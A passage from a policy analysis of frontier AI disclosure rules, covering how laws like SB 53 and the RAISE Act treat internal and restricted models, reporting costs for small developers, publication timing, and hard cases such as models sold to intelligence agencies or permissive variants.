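Coverage is clearest for outside customers, because the RAISE Act defines deployment much as SB 53 does, and the proposed federal law covers access "outside the custody of the developer". For internal models, SB 53 and the RAISE Act refer to "extensive" use without defining it. EU coverage of internal models is also less certain, although Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that such models are exempt.

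The second gap affects restricted models almost as much as internal ones. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company may not have to report this if it judged each change too small to matter. GPT-5.5-Cyber also became more capable after launch under the same name. Vetted customers might notice, but a member of the public comparing the name with an old card would not.

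Regulators usually learn about products partly from users, independent researchers, journalists and competitors. They still get some of this information about a restricted model, because the developer often announces it and customers can describe their experience. But independent researchers generally can't test the model, and customers may hesitate to criticize a company that controls their access.

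People outside a company may know nothing about a model it uses only internally. Regulators can demand documents only if they know which company to ask and what to ask for. Under New York's registration requirement, officials learn who the large developers are, but not which models they are running.

### Costs for small developers and defenders

A long report is a heavier burden for a startup than for Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's 2025 proposal suggested exempting smaller developers, with possible cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. A startup with $250 million in revenue would be exempt from California's risk summaries but covered under Anthropic's example revenue cutoff.

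Lawmakers could also require a shorter report instead of exempting the developer from reporting risk. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* identifies four priority questions for internal models, two of which also suit a restricted model: how its abilities differ from those of public models, and what safeguards it has. A startup could answer both in a few pages. According to the paper, most of the cost would probably come from setting up the reporting process, and later reports would cost less, but it did not measure these costs.

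Documentation could also delay access for defenders. If a developer had to finish a full card before giving its first customer access, a hospital or software maker might wait weeks for a tool that could find flaws in its systems. A two-week wait would have taken up about 7% of the time before a model comparable to Mythos Preview became downloadable.

Publishing on the first day can alert attackers before the first customers have started repairs. A law could therefore require a full report to regulators at first supply but give the developer up to 30 days to publish its card. The developer would have to publish sooner if news of the model leaked. This would delay the public warning slightly but prevent developers from putting off the card until "a later date".

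### Three hard cases

The table shows what the public would receive under each rule in three difficult cases.

| Case | General availability | Outside supply | Capability | Regulators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model built for one intelligence agency | Nothing | A report, probably with heavy redactions | The same, if the model is dangerous enough | Nothing |
| A model sold to a single company | Nothing | A report when the company gets access | A report during internal use if the model is dangerous enough, otherwise nothing | Nothing |
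| A permissive variant of an already documented model | Nothing new | An update, if the rule covers changes in safeguards | Possibly nothing, if its abilities have not changed | Nothing new |

An intelligence agency has the strongest case for secrecy, because even a list of the model's abilities could reveal what the agency is trying to do. The developer could still publish a short notice that the model exists and that an independent reviewer has assessed its risks, unless the contract itself is secret. Anthropic announced Claude Gov publicly, so such a notice is sometimes possible.

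The confidential report would also need to go to someone independent of the customer. Under the 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models. If that agency were the customer, the same official would both judge the model and benefit from it. A congressional intelligence committee would be more independent.

How much a developer should publish about a model sold to a single company depends on how the company uses it. A power company that uses an autonomous model to run part of the grid could expose millions of people to its mistakes. A publisher that uses an equally capable model to edit manuscripts creates much less risk of that kind, although someone could still steal the model. A rule that requires a report whenever a developer supplies a model to an outside customer would cover both cases. That seems right for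 a frontier model, but the report on the publisher's model could be shorter. The law would also need to specify whether a parent company or subsidiary counts as an outside customer. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the duty by selling to its own affiliate.

Rules based only on ability could have missed GPT-5.6-Cyber, the permissive variant, because OpenAI gave it the same risk rating as Sol. Anthropic's 2025 post would require an updated card when a developer substantially revises a model, which could cover a change in refusals. But the accompanying framework refers to "the addition of a substantial and new capability", which might not cover such a change.

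A law could instead require developers to measure what share of dangerous requests each version completes, and to publish an addendum if that share rises by more than, say, ten percentage points. GPT-5.6-Cyber would have needed an addendum, but Sol with its cyber filters removed would not. An outside tester should choose the requests, because a developer could pick ones that both versions refuse.
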